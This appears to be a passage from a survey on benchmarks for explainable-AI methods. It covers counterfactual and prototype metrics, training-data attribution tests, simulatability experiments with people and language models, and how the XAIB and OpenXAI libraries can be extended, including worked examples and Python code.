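Neither A nor B is better on every metric, so both remain after the first step. In the second step, the better counterfactual gets 0 and the worse one gets 1 on each of sparsity, proximity and plausibility. With $p=1$, A gets (0, 0, 1) and B gets (1, 1, 0), so A is closer to the ideal (0, 0, 0). With $p=2$, their proximity scores are reversed, so B is closer. The procedure is easy to run because it doesn't require applicants' preferences, but it leaves the decision to whoever chose the metrics.

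### Do the metrics match people's ratings?

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals. The counterfactuals all came from CEGP and explained XGBoost classifiers on three tabular datasets about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each person saw 12 counterfactuals and answered five questions about each, including whether it was plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the answers into one quality score and compared it with seven automatic metrics.

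Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with people's ratings, at 0.307. This metric divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. The other six metrics, including sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data, had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results also differed by dataset. On the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and the diversity of the changed features correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). On the obesity dataset, most correlations were positive, and on the heart disease dataset, none was significant.

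Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, but it may show the opposite. On their rating scale, 1 meant "Definitely Yes" and 4 meant "Definitely No", and they don't mention reversing it. The average for understandability, 1.87, makes more sense if low numbers are good. If the correlations use the same coding, a negative correlation means people preferred larger changes, and the trust score's positive correlation means people liked high-scoring counterfactuals less. The correlations are weak under either coding.

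Combining metrics didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of statistical model. When predicting the ratings of new counterfactuals, every kind of model with a reported mean did worse on average than guessing the average rating.

Each dataset had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals, enough to detect correlations of about 0.5 or more, so the study could miss moderate relationships. Individual raters also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any metric could have matched their ratings. All the counterfactuals came from one method, so the study provides little evidence about whether the metrics can distinguish a good method from a bad one.

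The **CounterEval** dataset could help researchers develop better metrics. It contains 30 scenarios, which 206 people rated for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The scenarios are short texts based on the output of methods run on tabular data, and some were edited to vary their quality. In one, a woman who works 20 hours a week learns that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed the ratings of the 196 people who passed their quality checks.

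The seven other ratings explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Feasibility (whether the person could realistically make the change) and trust (whether the change would have the promised effect) mattered most, but the other five still explained 58% on their own. Complexity was largely independent of the other ratings, so a longer list of changes doesn't necessarily make an explanation less satisfying.

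The predictors were ratings from the same people who reported their satisfaction, so these figures don't show that a computer can predict satisfaction. Someone who liked a scenario may have given it high marks on everything. But Domnich and colleagues identify a likely gap in the automatic metrics. Proximity is the same for a 10,000 rise in income whether the person is a part-time student or close to retirement, although the student may find the rise much easier to achieve. CEL lets users mark features that cannot change, but none of its four main metrics measures how hard the permitted changes are.

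### ProtoScore for prototypes

*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents *ProtoScore*, a benchmark for networks that learn prototypes, such as one heartbeat that represents many normal heartbeats. The network must have an encoder, which compresses each input into a short vector, and a decoder, which turns vectors back into inputs. Most of the metrics measure distances between these vectors, so the benchmark cannot score prototypes for a model that doesn't produce them.

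ProtoScore has nine metrics, seven based on Co-12 properties and two new ones. All of them are meant to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores better:

- Correctness is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same prediction as for their prototype.
- Consistency compares prototypes from repeated training runs.
- Continuity checks whether inputs keep nearly the same prototype after small random changes.
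- Contrastivity is the average distance between prototypes.
- Covariate complexity measures whether each prototype lies close to its own group and far from others.
- Compactness falls as the number of prototypes rises.
- Confidence is higher when inputs lie close to their prototypes.
- Input completeness is the share of groups with a prototype near their centre.
- Cohesion measures how clearly the encoder separates the groups.

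Compactness is $e^{-0.08(M-1)}$, where $M$ is the number of prototypes, so four prototypes score 0.79 and ten score 0.49. Confidence is $e^{-\bar{D}}$, where $\bar{D}$ is the average distance from an input to its nearest prototype, so it depends on the scale of the encoder's output vectors. If an encoder halved all its outputs and the rest of the network compensated, the predictions would stay the same, but a confidence of 0.50 would rise to 0.71 and contrastivity would fall by half.

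Monke and colleagues say the metrics also apply to images and to time series with several variables, but they tested only single-variable time series. They compared two prototype methods, MAP and MSP, on six classification datasets. They trained five models with each method on ECG200, a set of heart recordings, and the table shows the averages.

| | MAP | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.82 | 0.96 |
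| Input completeness | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Total of all nine metrics | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Total without input completeness | 0.66 | 0.66 |

MAP's whole lead on this dataset comes from one metric, which uses a strict cut-off. A prototype counts only if it is closer to the centre of a group than the group's average member is. A prototype that narrowly misses the cut-off scores zero, the same as one far from every group. Monke and colleagues warn that the total score can hide weaknesses in individual properties.

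### Testing influence by retraining

The direct way to test an influence estimate is to delete the training record, retrain the model and measure how the output changes. This takes one training run per record. For 5,000 handwritten digits, *dattri* (2024) provides 5,000 retrained copies of a logistic regression and 5,000 of a small neural network. Retraining once per record is impractical for a language model with millions of training documents.

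A cheaper test trains the model on a few hundred random subsets of the data. As *FrED* (2026) explains, the linear datamodeling score assumes that influences add up. For each subset $S_j$, it sums the estimated influences $\tau_i$ of the records in the subset:

$$g(S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i$$

The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the outputs of the retrained models. Suppose a method estimates that record 17 raises our applicant's rejection score by 0.06, record 8 by 0.03 and record 31 by 0.01, while record 23 lowers it by 0.02.

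| Records in the training subset | Sum of influences | Rejection score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 17 and 8 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 17 and 23 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 8 and 23 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 31 and 23 | −0.01 | 0.55 |

The method gets the middle two in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8. A real test would use much larger subsets. Adding up influences can fail when records are duplicates, because deleting one of two identical records may change nothing, while deleting both changes a lot.

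Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Bergson*, a software library for influence methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and averaged the scores over 50 test passages.

| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The complete training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few points during training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.257 |
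| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC's score suggests that adding up influences works well in this setting, since its estimates use the same sum. The other methods' low scores must therefore come mostly from their approximations. But MAGIC has to follow the training run step by step, so someone who downloads a finished model can use MAGIC only for their own fine-tuning.

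For larger models, one retraining run can still be a useful check. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the 10% of training tokens that contributed most to a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on biosecurity questions. Removing them raised the model's loss, a measure of its error, by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%.

### The identical class test

Hanawa and colleagues proposed two tests that don't require retraining the model for each deleted record. One of them, the identical class test, requires the top-ranked training record to belong to the class the model predicted. It resembles XAIB's same-class check, and *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) gives the same chance level, 1/C for C balanced classes.

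The identical subclass test is harder. It randomly merges the original classes into two groups, for example cats and lorries in group A and frogs and aeroplanes in group B. The model learns only the groups, but the test still requires the top-ranked record for a cat to be a cat.

Hanawa and colleagues used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with logistic regression and neural networks. This table gives the average pass rates of three methods that compare gradients:

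| Method | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the test case's gradient and each training record's gradient, and Grad-Cos also divides by the gradients' lengths. Without that division, a few records with very large gradients can rank first for almost every test case. If the test case has the gradient (1, 0), Grad-Dot gives 0.9 to a similar record with the gradient (0.9, 0.1) and 5 to a dissimilar one with (5, 20). Grad-Cos gives them 0.99 and 0.24.

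Hanawa and colleagues present the tests as minimum requirements for explanations that users would find plausible. The tests don't show which method estimates influence best. If a mislabelled record from another class had the largest effect on the model, a method that correctly ranked it first would fail. A method that picked a random record from the predicted class would always pass the first test, and would pass the second 20% of the time if each group contained five equally common classes.

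### CATT: tracing facts in a language model

For language models, a common test is whether a method can find the documents from which the model learned a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one such benchmark, CATT, in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. If $N$ documents support a fact, the score is the share of them that appear among the $N$ documents the method ranks highest.

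CATT changes one property of the data at a time. With 50 made-up functions and one document per function, TRAK scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC scored 0.70. With 50 documents per function, TRAK scored below 0.1 and EK-FAC scored 0.45. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK's score dropped to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document contain the fact, but standard methods average over all of them. The usual training loss makes this worse. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$, the gradient of that loss is

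$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

where $L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the model has learned a fact well and gives the answer token a probability of 0.99, the factor is only 0.01. A filler word with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.7. The study therefore switched to $L_{\text{odds}}$ and kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with distractors, this raised Grad-Dot's score from 0.01 to 1.00. Either change alone gave only 0.30 or 0.35.

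CATT tests whether a method finds documents that support a fact, not whether removing those documents would change the model's answer. With 50 documents per fact, removing any one of them might change nothing. BM25, a search formula that matches words without using the model, did well throughout, even though it would return the same documents for an untrained model.

Yu and colleagues therefore also ran a retraining test on an older benchmark, FTRACE-TREX. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased this drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is better evidence that the changes help to find influential documents, although choosing the top ten tokens made little difference in this test.

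Other benchmarks give conflicting results for BM25. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the supporting documents, for example Microsoft with Google, so that matching words would no longer reveal the answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BM25 then ranked 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 63% for a method that uses the cosine similarity of gradients. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks differ in their documents, questions and tasks all at once, so nobody can tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

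*DATE-LM* also tests whether methods can find toxic training examples. When the rest of the data was ordinary conversation, comparing the Llama model's internal representations of texts worked almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.989. That score fell to 0.585 after Jiao and colleagues added polite refusals of toxic requests, apparently because the method had relied largely on the topic or style of the examples. The score of WildGuard, a classifier built to detect harmful text, barely changed (0.827 to 0.817).

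### Concepts and internal features

A concept is a property that people can name, such as "striped" or "has a beak". Concept explanations describe a model's behaviour in terms of concepts instead of pixels. To look for concepts inside a network, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, but nobody labels the features in advance.

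Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, test sparse autoencoders on vision models by comparing their features with concepts that people have marked in images. The matching procedure allows several features to represent one concept. For example, if 100 images contain stripes, and one feature is active on 60 of them and another on 30 of the rest, the two features together cover 90. This procedure consistently did better than matching each concept with a single feature. The researchers also changed specific attributes to check the matches.

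A good match shows that the network represents something like stripes, but not that stripes affect its answer. Testing that would require changing the feature and observing the output. Matching several features from among thousands also makes accidental matches more likely, so it is important to check the matches on new images.

### Data types, tasks and models

Most of these benchmarks cover one data type and a small range of models:

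| Benchmark or study | Explanations | Data types | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEL | Counterfactuals | Tables | Classification, regression | Logistic and linear regression, neural network |
| Liedeker and colleagues | Counterfactuals | Tables | Classification | XGBoost |
| CounterEval | Counterfactuals | Tables, described in words | Ratings of finished explanations | None run during the test |
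| ProtoScore | Prototypes | Single-variable time series | Classification | Networks with an encoder and decoder |
| Hanawa and colleagues | Training records | Images, text, tables | Classification | Logistic regression, neural networks |
| Bergson's retraining test | Training records | Text | Predicting the next token | GPT-2 |
| CATT | Training records | Text | Answering with one token | Qwen3.5-4B |
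| DATE-LM | Training records | Text | Data selection, toxicity filtering, fact tracing | Language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Klotz and colleagues | Internal features | Images | Matching human concepts | Vision models |

In the grid of 108 combinations, CEL fills counterfactual cells only in the rows for tables. It treats digit images as table rows, as XAIB does. The tests by Hanawa and colleagues are the only ones here that cover three data types. None of the benchmarks in the table would score the counterfactual for the film review, where removing "not" makes the rating negative. A proximity metric could count the changed words, but a plausibility metric would need a model of which sentences people write.

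## Comparing explanations of different types on one scale

A bank can test feature-importance methods with one benchmark and counterfactual methods with another, but it still has to decide which type of explanation to give its loan officers. A benchmark that covers several types can help with this decision only if its scores are comparable across types.

A benchmark that covers several explanation types can be designed in three ways. It can rank explanations only within each type. It can measure the same property for every type, such as stability, but with a different formula for each. Or it can measure one outcome that any explanation might improve, such as how well people predict the model's decisions.

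XAIB's separate results pages can help the bank choose among explainers of one type, but they don't show which type is better. Ranks like LATEC's wouldn't solve this, because a metric can rank only the explainers it can score.

### Why 0.9 and 0.6 are not comparable

XAIB's metrics also illustrate the second design, with paired formulas for the same property. Suppose a benchmark adds a little noise to ten loan applications and measures how stable the explanations are. For importance scores, stability is 1 minus the distance between the old and new scores. For selected examples, it is the share of applicants for whom the explainer returns the same record. Importance scores get 0.9 and examples get 0.6. (These numbers are invented.)

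For all ten applicants, the noise lowered the score for debts from 0.55 to 0.45 and raised the score for income from 0.45 to 0.55. Each score moved by only 0.1, but the main reason for the rejection changed from debts to income. The example explainer returned the same past applicant before and after the noise in six cases. In the other four, it returned a different one whose figures differed from the first one's by just 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

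| Formula | Importance scores | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| A different one for each type | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Share with the same main field or the same record | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 minus the average distance | 0.9 | 0.992 |

Importance scores rank first only when the formulas differ. Even the last row doesn't use a common scale, because 0.1 of importance and 0.1 of the range of incomes are different quantities.

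Baselines can align the ends of the two scales. If the random explainer counts as 0 and the constant one as 1, XAIB's published noise results become 0.87 for SHAP, 0.73 for LIME and 0.62 for nearest neighbours with straight-line distance. But between those ends, the SHAP and LIME values still measure how far scores moved, while the nearest-neighbour value measures how many records matched. None of the three measures how much an explanation helps a loan officer.

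### Simulatability

A common outcome avoids the problem of units. Simulatability is how well a person, or a second model, can predict the explained model's outputs. The benefit of an explanation is

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}$$

Suppose loan officers correctly predict the decisions of a bank's model on 12 of 20 new applications. After studying importance scores for earlier applicants, they predict 14 correctly. A similar group studies selected examples instead and improves from 12 to 15. The gains of 10 and 15 percentage points are on the same scale because both count correct predictions.

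The test has two common versions. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. Despite the name, the alteration doesn't have to change the output.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions with five kinds of explanation:

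- LIME showed up to five features with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule under which the model would very probably repeat its prediction.
- Decision Boundary showed a sequence of edits that led to a different prediction.
- Prototype showed the most similar learned case, along with importance scores for the features that made it similar.
- Composite combined all four.

The text data were 10,662 film review excerpts, which the model classified as positive or negative. The tabular data came from Adult, a census dataset, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

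In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then reviewed the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for altered inputs before and after seeing explanations for the original inputs. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions of each class, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

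The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. It groups the same responses twice, by type of data and by type of test. Bold marks the results with p < 0.05.

| | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
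| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

LIME helped on tabular data, and Prototype helped in the counterfactual test. No explanation clearly helped on text, and combining all four didn't clearly help anywhere. In one failure, Anchor's rule for a film review consisted of the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied when the altered review said "teary" instead.

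Even the two positive results are uncertain. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach p < 0.05 by chance if no explanation had any effect. Participants also answered the same questions twice, so practice may account for some of the gains, although it shouldn't favour one type over another. Prototype is a neural network that explains its own predictions, so participants who saw its explanations were predicting the output of a different model from the other participants.

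The experiment also doesn't show that one type of explanation is better than another. On tabular data, LIME's gain was 9.6 points larger than Prototype's, but the margin of error on that difference is roughly 13 points if the two estimates are independent.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction. They found no evidence that participants predicted the model's output more accurately when they rated explanations higher. Asking participants which explanations they found useful would therefore have been easier than testing their predictions, but a poor substitute.

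The time and money this kind of test requires are therefore a serious objection to it. Reducing the margin of error from 13 points to 5 would take about seven times as many responses, and testing each new explainer requires new participants. Dembinsky and colleagues say automatic metrics save time and money, but they still call evaluation with people the gold standard for judging whether explanations help.

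### Language models in place of people

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reduced the cost by using GPT-5-mini as the predictor. The study explained three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini received a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The table gives the gain from adding the explanation, averaged over the three models and based on 1,204 pairs of questions.

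| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 21.5 |
| Feature importance: top sentence | 13.8 |
| Feature importance: top sentence and token | 8.6 |
| Justification the model wrote after answering | 3.5 |
| Feature importance: top evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 |
| Feature importance: top token | −0.3 |

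Whether feature importance or free text scores higher depends on which forms of them a benchmark compares. Feature importance would score higher if the benchmark compared top sentences with justifications written afterwards, but not if it used top tokens instead.

The rewording result supports another objection, that these tests depend on how explanations are displayed. GPT-4o-mini reworded evidence from the same explainer, with instructions to add nothing, yet most of the benefit disappeared. One reply is that users always see an explanation in some display, so a benchmark should score the explainer and its display together. A benchmark can also vary the display. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 people to explanations in sentences, tables or graphics, and their main results held when they controlled for the format.

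Hong and Roth also trained smaller models to imitate the three question-answering models, using either the answers alone or the answers plus explanations. Only reasoning written before the answer consistently improved the imitation. For feature importance, the gains from training correlated weakly or negatively with GPT-5-mini's gains. The choice of stand-in can therefore affect how useful a type of explanation appears.

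### Explanations that leak the answer

An explanation that just states "the model rejected this applicant" would let anyone predict that decision perfectly. LIME comes close to doing this because it displays an estimate of the model's output. Hase and Bansal prevented this leakage by testing people on inputs other than the ones explained.

Separate inputs don't prevent every leak, because an explanation can also help someone solve the task. In one of Hong and Roth's cases, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the model's reasoning, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer, but the same reasoning from any other source would also have helped to answer the question.

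Hong and Roth tested for this by giving GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted. The remaining 5.8 points are a cautious estimate of what the reasoning revealed about Llama in particular, since the three models probably behave alike in some ways.

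A language model may also be good enough at the task to guess correctly without any explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compared concepts, feature importance and written rationales on text classification, with four language models as predictors. Three of the four showed small gains from explanations, but Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern.

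The predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task description and class names. Half of the test cases were errors by the explained model, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. A score of 0.7 means that the predictors also matched at least 40% of the errors, without any information about the model. In a test with the professions dentist, physician and surgeon, two methods both scored 0.712, though one described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" and the other with "Scholarship" and "Professor".

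Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" stops the predictor from relying on the names, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose only concepts were the class names, so the predictor could learn that Class_0 meant "surgeon". This baseline contained no information about how the model worked, yet it beat every real concept method.

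They recommend including such a baseline in every test with hidden class names, along with more of the model's errors, harder tasks and several predictors. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't use step-by-step reasoning. Stronger predictors might use explanations better, but might also need them less.

### The best type depends on the purpose

Studies can measure outcomes other than how well people predict the model. Röber and colleagues measured three outcomes in one study of house prices. Their participants received no explanation, SHAP scores, a single counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature.

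Only interval counterfactuals significantly improved participants' estimates of the true price, compared with no explanation. They also made people more willing to let the AI estimate the price, but only when all the features were visible. None of the explanation types significantly improved participants' predictions of the AI's output, which is the simulatability test. Röber and colleagues describe interval counterfactuals as clearly superior to the other explanations, although they report no significant differences between the explanation types.

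*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) proposes choosing one outcome for each purpose. The researchers adapted five earlier studies with people and gave the tasks to 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. Four of the studies compared different kinds of explanation. In the last column, 1 means the language models ranked the explanations in the same order as people's results did.

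| Purpose and outcome | Ranking from people's results, best first | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to judge blood alcohol levels: accuracy on new cases | Counterfactuals (63.6%), causal explanations (61.4%), no explanation (59.0%) | 0.71 |
| Deciding with AI advice on census data: accuracy | Similar examples, no AI advice, feature importance | 0.67 |
| Improving a medical model: accuracy after retraining | Data summaries with feature importance and rules, data summaries alone, feature importance and rules alone | 0.57 |
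| Recommending films: stated interest in watching | Similar users' ratings, film features, statistics | 0.76 |

The census study used the same Adult dataset as Hase and Bansal, but examples did better than feature importance. The models, explainers and participants also differed, so the purpose may not be the only reason for the different result. Still, importance scores could help people predict a model without helping them notice when it is wrong. *Comparables XAI* (2026) cites other user studies in which examples did better than feature importance, and attributes this to the intuitive appeal of examples.

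The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because most of these studies compared only three conditions. A random ordering of three conditions has a correlation of 0.5 or higher with the human ranking half the time. On the census data, all 14 language models had positive correlations, but only four reproduced the human ranking exactly and nine scored 0.5. A second version of that study used short biographies. Kenny and colleagues left it out of the main results because the language models did so well without help.

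They suggest using language models to shortlist explanations, then optionally running a pilot with people. About 100 responses per language model were enough to recover 93% of the pairwise orderings in that model's full results, which makes the method easy to repeat. However, the 93% measures agreement with the language model's own ranking, not with people's.

In *Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Moiseev and colleagues treat automatic metrics only as proxies because interpretability depends on human perception. They therefore call for experiments with people as well when a system greatly affects people's lives.

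Experiments with people can't replace faithfulness tests either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may misrepresent the model and give users unjustified confidence in it. The bank could therefore use automatic tests to reject explanations that misdescribe its model, then test which of the rest help its loan officers catch the model's mistakes.

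## Adding new parts and keeping results comparable

To test explainers on its own model, the bank has to connect the model, its loan records and perhaps its own explainer to someone else's benchmark. How much new code this takes depends on the benchmark's interfaces, the functions and data formats its parts use to work together. Good interfaces make a benchmark easier to extend, but each added part produces more scores under more varied conditions, which makes the scores harder to compare.

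### How XAIB connects its parts

XAIB is a Python library. *Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* sets out what each kind of part has to provide:

| Part | What it provides | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Data points with named fields | `item`: (30,000, 18,000, 2); `label`: 1 |
| Model | Functions to train, evaluate, predict, save and load | The bank's scoring model |
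| Explainer | A function that takes inputs and a model and returns explanations | LIME |
| Metric | A function that computes a score, plus a record of how it got that score | The small noise check |

Named fields let a dataset hold several kinds of data without mixing them up. The bank could add a scanned letter to each application under the name `letter`, and a metric that reads `item` would still get the same three numbers.

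A wrapper is a short piece of code that gives a model the functions XAIB requires, whatever commands the model uses. The functions resemble scikit-learn's, so many users will find them familiar. If the bank's model is already trained, the training function can do nothing, as in the template on XAIB's package page.

In XAIB, users configure each explainer before the run. They give LIME the training data and class labels when they create it, for example. During the run, XAIB passes every explainer just a batch of inputs and a model, so the evaluation code doesn't have to handle LIME's settings. Moiseev and colleagues call this design inversion of control. They write in one passage that explainers also receive the model in advance, but their code examples supply it with each batch. Supplying the model with each batch is more practical, because the model randomisation check can then give the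 same explainer a different model.

Each metric in XAIB stores its value, its creation time, whether higher or lower is better, and references to the dataset and model. XAIB saves these records to files, so a user can trace a score back to the setup that produced it.

### Adding an explainer

Suppose an analyst at the bank wants an explainer that replaces each field with the average applicant's value and records how the rejection score changes. Following XAIB's *Add explainer*, the analyst could write:

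```python
class AverageExplainer(Explainer):
    def __init__(self, train_ds, *args, **kwargs):
        super().__init__(*args, **kwargs)
        self.name = 'average_explainer'
        rows = [train_ds[i]['item'] for i in range(len(train_ds))]
        self.average = np.mean(rows, axis=0)

    def predict(self, x, model, *args, **kwargs):
        x = np.asarray(x, dtype=float)
        original = model.predict(x)
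        scores = np.zeros(x.shape)
        for j in range(x.shape[1]):
            altered = x.copy()
            altered[:, j] = self.average[j]
            scores[:, j] = original - model.predict(altered)
        return scores
```

The upper function computes the averages once, before the run, and the lower one produces the explanations. For the loan applicant from the first section, the lower function returns 0.10 for income, 0.20 for debts and 0.01 for years in the job.

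This works only if the model's `predict` function returns the rejection score. If it returns the decision, with 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval, the explainer returns 0, 1 and 0, because only averaging out the debts brings this applicant's score below the threshold. Both versions fit the interface and run without an error, so the analyst has to check whether `predict` returns a score or a decision.

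The analyst can then try the explainer on one of XAIB's datasets with a support vector machine. To include it in XAIB permanently, they add the class to the source code and register its name in a factory, code that creates parts with default settings.

Adding a metric is similar, but the template on XAIB's package page won't run as printed because it lacks a comma and uses two different names for the explainer.

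### Adding a dataset, and what text would require

According to XAIB's *Add dataset*, a user adds a dataset by writing a class that loads the training and test data, returns the record at a given position and reports the number of records. The example then trains a support vector machine on the new data and runs the standard metrics. To add its loan records, the bank would need little more than this class and a wrapper for its model.

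Film reviews would take much more work:

| Part | Problem with reviews | What somebody has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | None, since a field can hold text | A class that loads the reviews |
| Model | The supplied models expect rows of numbers | A wrapper that splits reviews into tokens and runs a text classifier |
| LIME and SHAP | The supplied versions score the columns of a table | Versions that score tokens |
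| Small noise check | Nobody can add 0.01 to a word | A rule for small changes, such as swapping synonyms, and a way to match tokens before and after |
| Nearest-neighbour explainer | It needs distances between reviews | Code that turns each review into a vector |
| Entropy of a selected example | Token numbers are arbitrary codes | A different measure of complexity |

Review length is another problem because XAIB's template for explainers returns the same number of scores for every input, while one review may have six tokens and another 200. The entropy of the importance scores also tends to rise with the number of tokens, so longer reviews would look harder to understand than shorter ones even if the explainer worked equally well on both.

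As a shortcut, the user could turn each review into a table row that counts how often each vocabulary word occurs. Most of XAIB's existing code would then run, but "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" would become the same row. The noise check would also produce impossible word counts, such as 1.01 for "bad". The test would use a table made from text, much as XAIB's digits dataset is a table made from images.

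XAIB could probably support a new data type without a complete rebuild, as Moiseev and colleagues claim, because the experiment code, stored records and results files could be reused. Most of the measurement code would be new. The Python package pnpxai goes further by making the data type a replaceable part. Its classes for images, text and time series control the later steps, and a base class lets users add other types.

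### The dispute over OpenXAI

Agarwal and colleagues write that users can readily add explainers, datasets, models and metrics to OpenXAI. The same claim on the OpenXAI website covers explainers, datasets and metrics, but not models. Moiseev and colleagues, however, write that users cannot run OpenXAI with their own data and model. Lee and colleagues mark OpenXAI as extensible in a comparison of seven toolkits.

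The comparison by Lee and colleagues has a single yes-or-no column for extensibility. They call their own XAI-Units extensible in the sense that it accepts custom explainers and metrics, so a "yes" doesn't necessarily mean that users can bring their own data and models.

The code examples in the OpenXAI paper and in OpenXAI's *quick start* are more informative:

| New part | Instructions | What the code examples suggest |
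|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Extend a class, add the code, and ask the maintainers to include it | Users can add one |
| Dataset | None in the quick start | The loader asks for the name of a dataset, but the evaluator accepts inputs and labels directly |
| Model | None in the quick start | The loader asks for a name, but the explainers and the evaluator accept a model directly |
| Metric | None in the quick start | The evaluator selects metrics by name, so a new one probably requires changing its code |

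Agarwal and colleagues also write that the loader can handle custom datasets, but they describe its input as the name of an existing OpenXAI dataset.

A bank with a PyTorch network could therefore probably skip both loaders and pass its own model and data to the evaluator. Some metrics still wouldn't work, such as those that compare explanations with the coefficients of a logistic regression. None of the examples use outside data, and the evaluator requires a dictionary of further settings that the quick start doesn't cover.

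So "cannot" is too strong, and "readily" is justified only for explainers. Moiseev and colleagues have a better case in criticising the documentation for not explaining how users can add their own parts. Anyone can change open-source code, so a benchmark's flexibility depends in practice on how much users have to write and work out alone.

### More parts, more scores

XAIB includes six datasets, three models, four feature-importance explainers (two of them baselines) and six feature-importance metrics, which allow up to 6 × 3 × 4 × 6 = 432 scores. The published feature-importance experiments omit the k-nearest neighbours model, which removes 144 of those scores.

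| One more | Additional scores |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 72 |
| Model | 144 |
| Explainer | 108 |
| Metric | 72 |

Doubling all four numbers would give 6,912 possible scores, 16 times as many. Adding a film-review dataset would nominally add 72, but none would be usable until somebody wrote a text model and suitable explainers. This is one reason joint coverage grows much more slowly than the list of supported parts.

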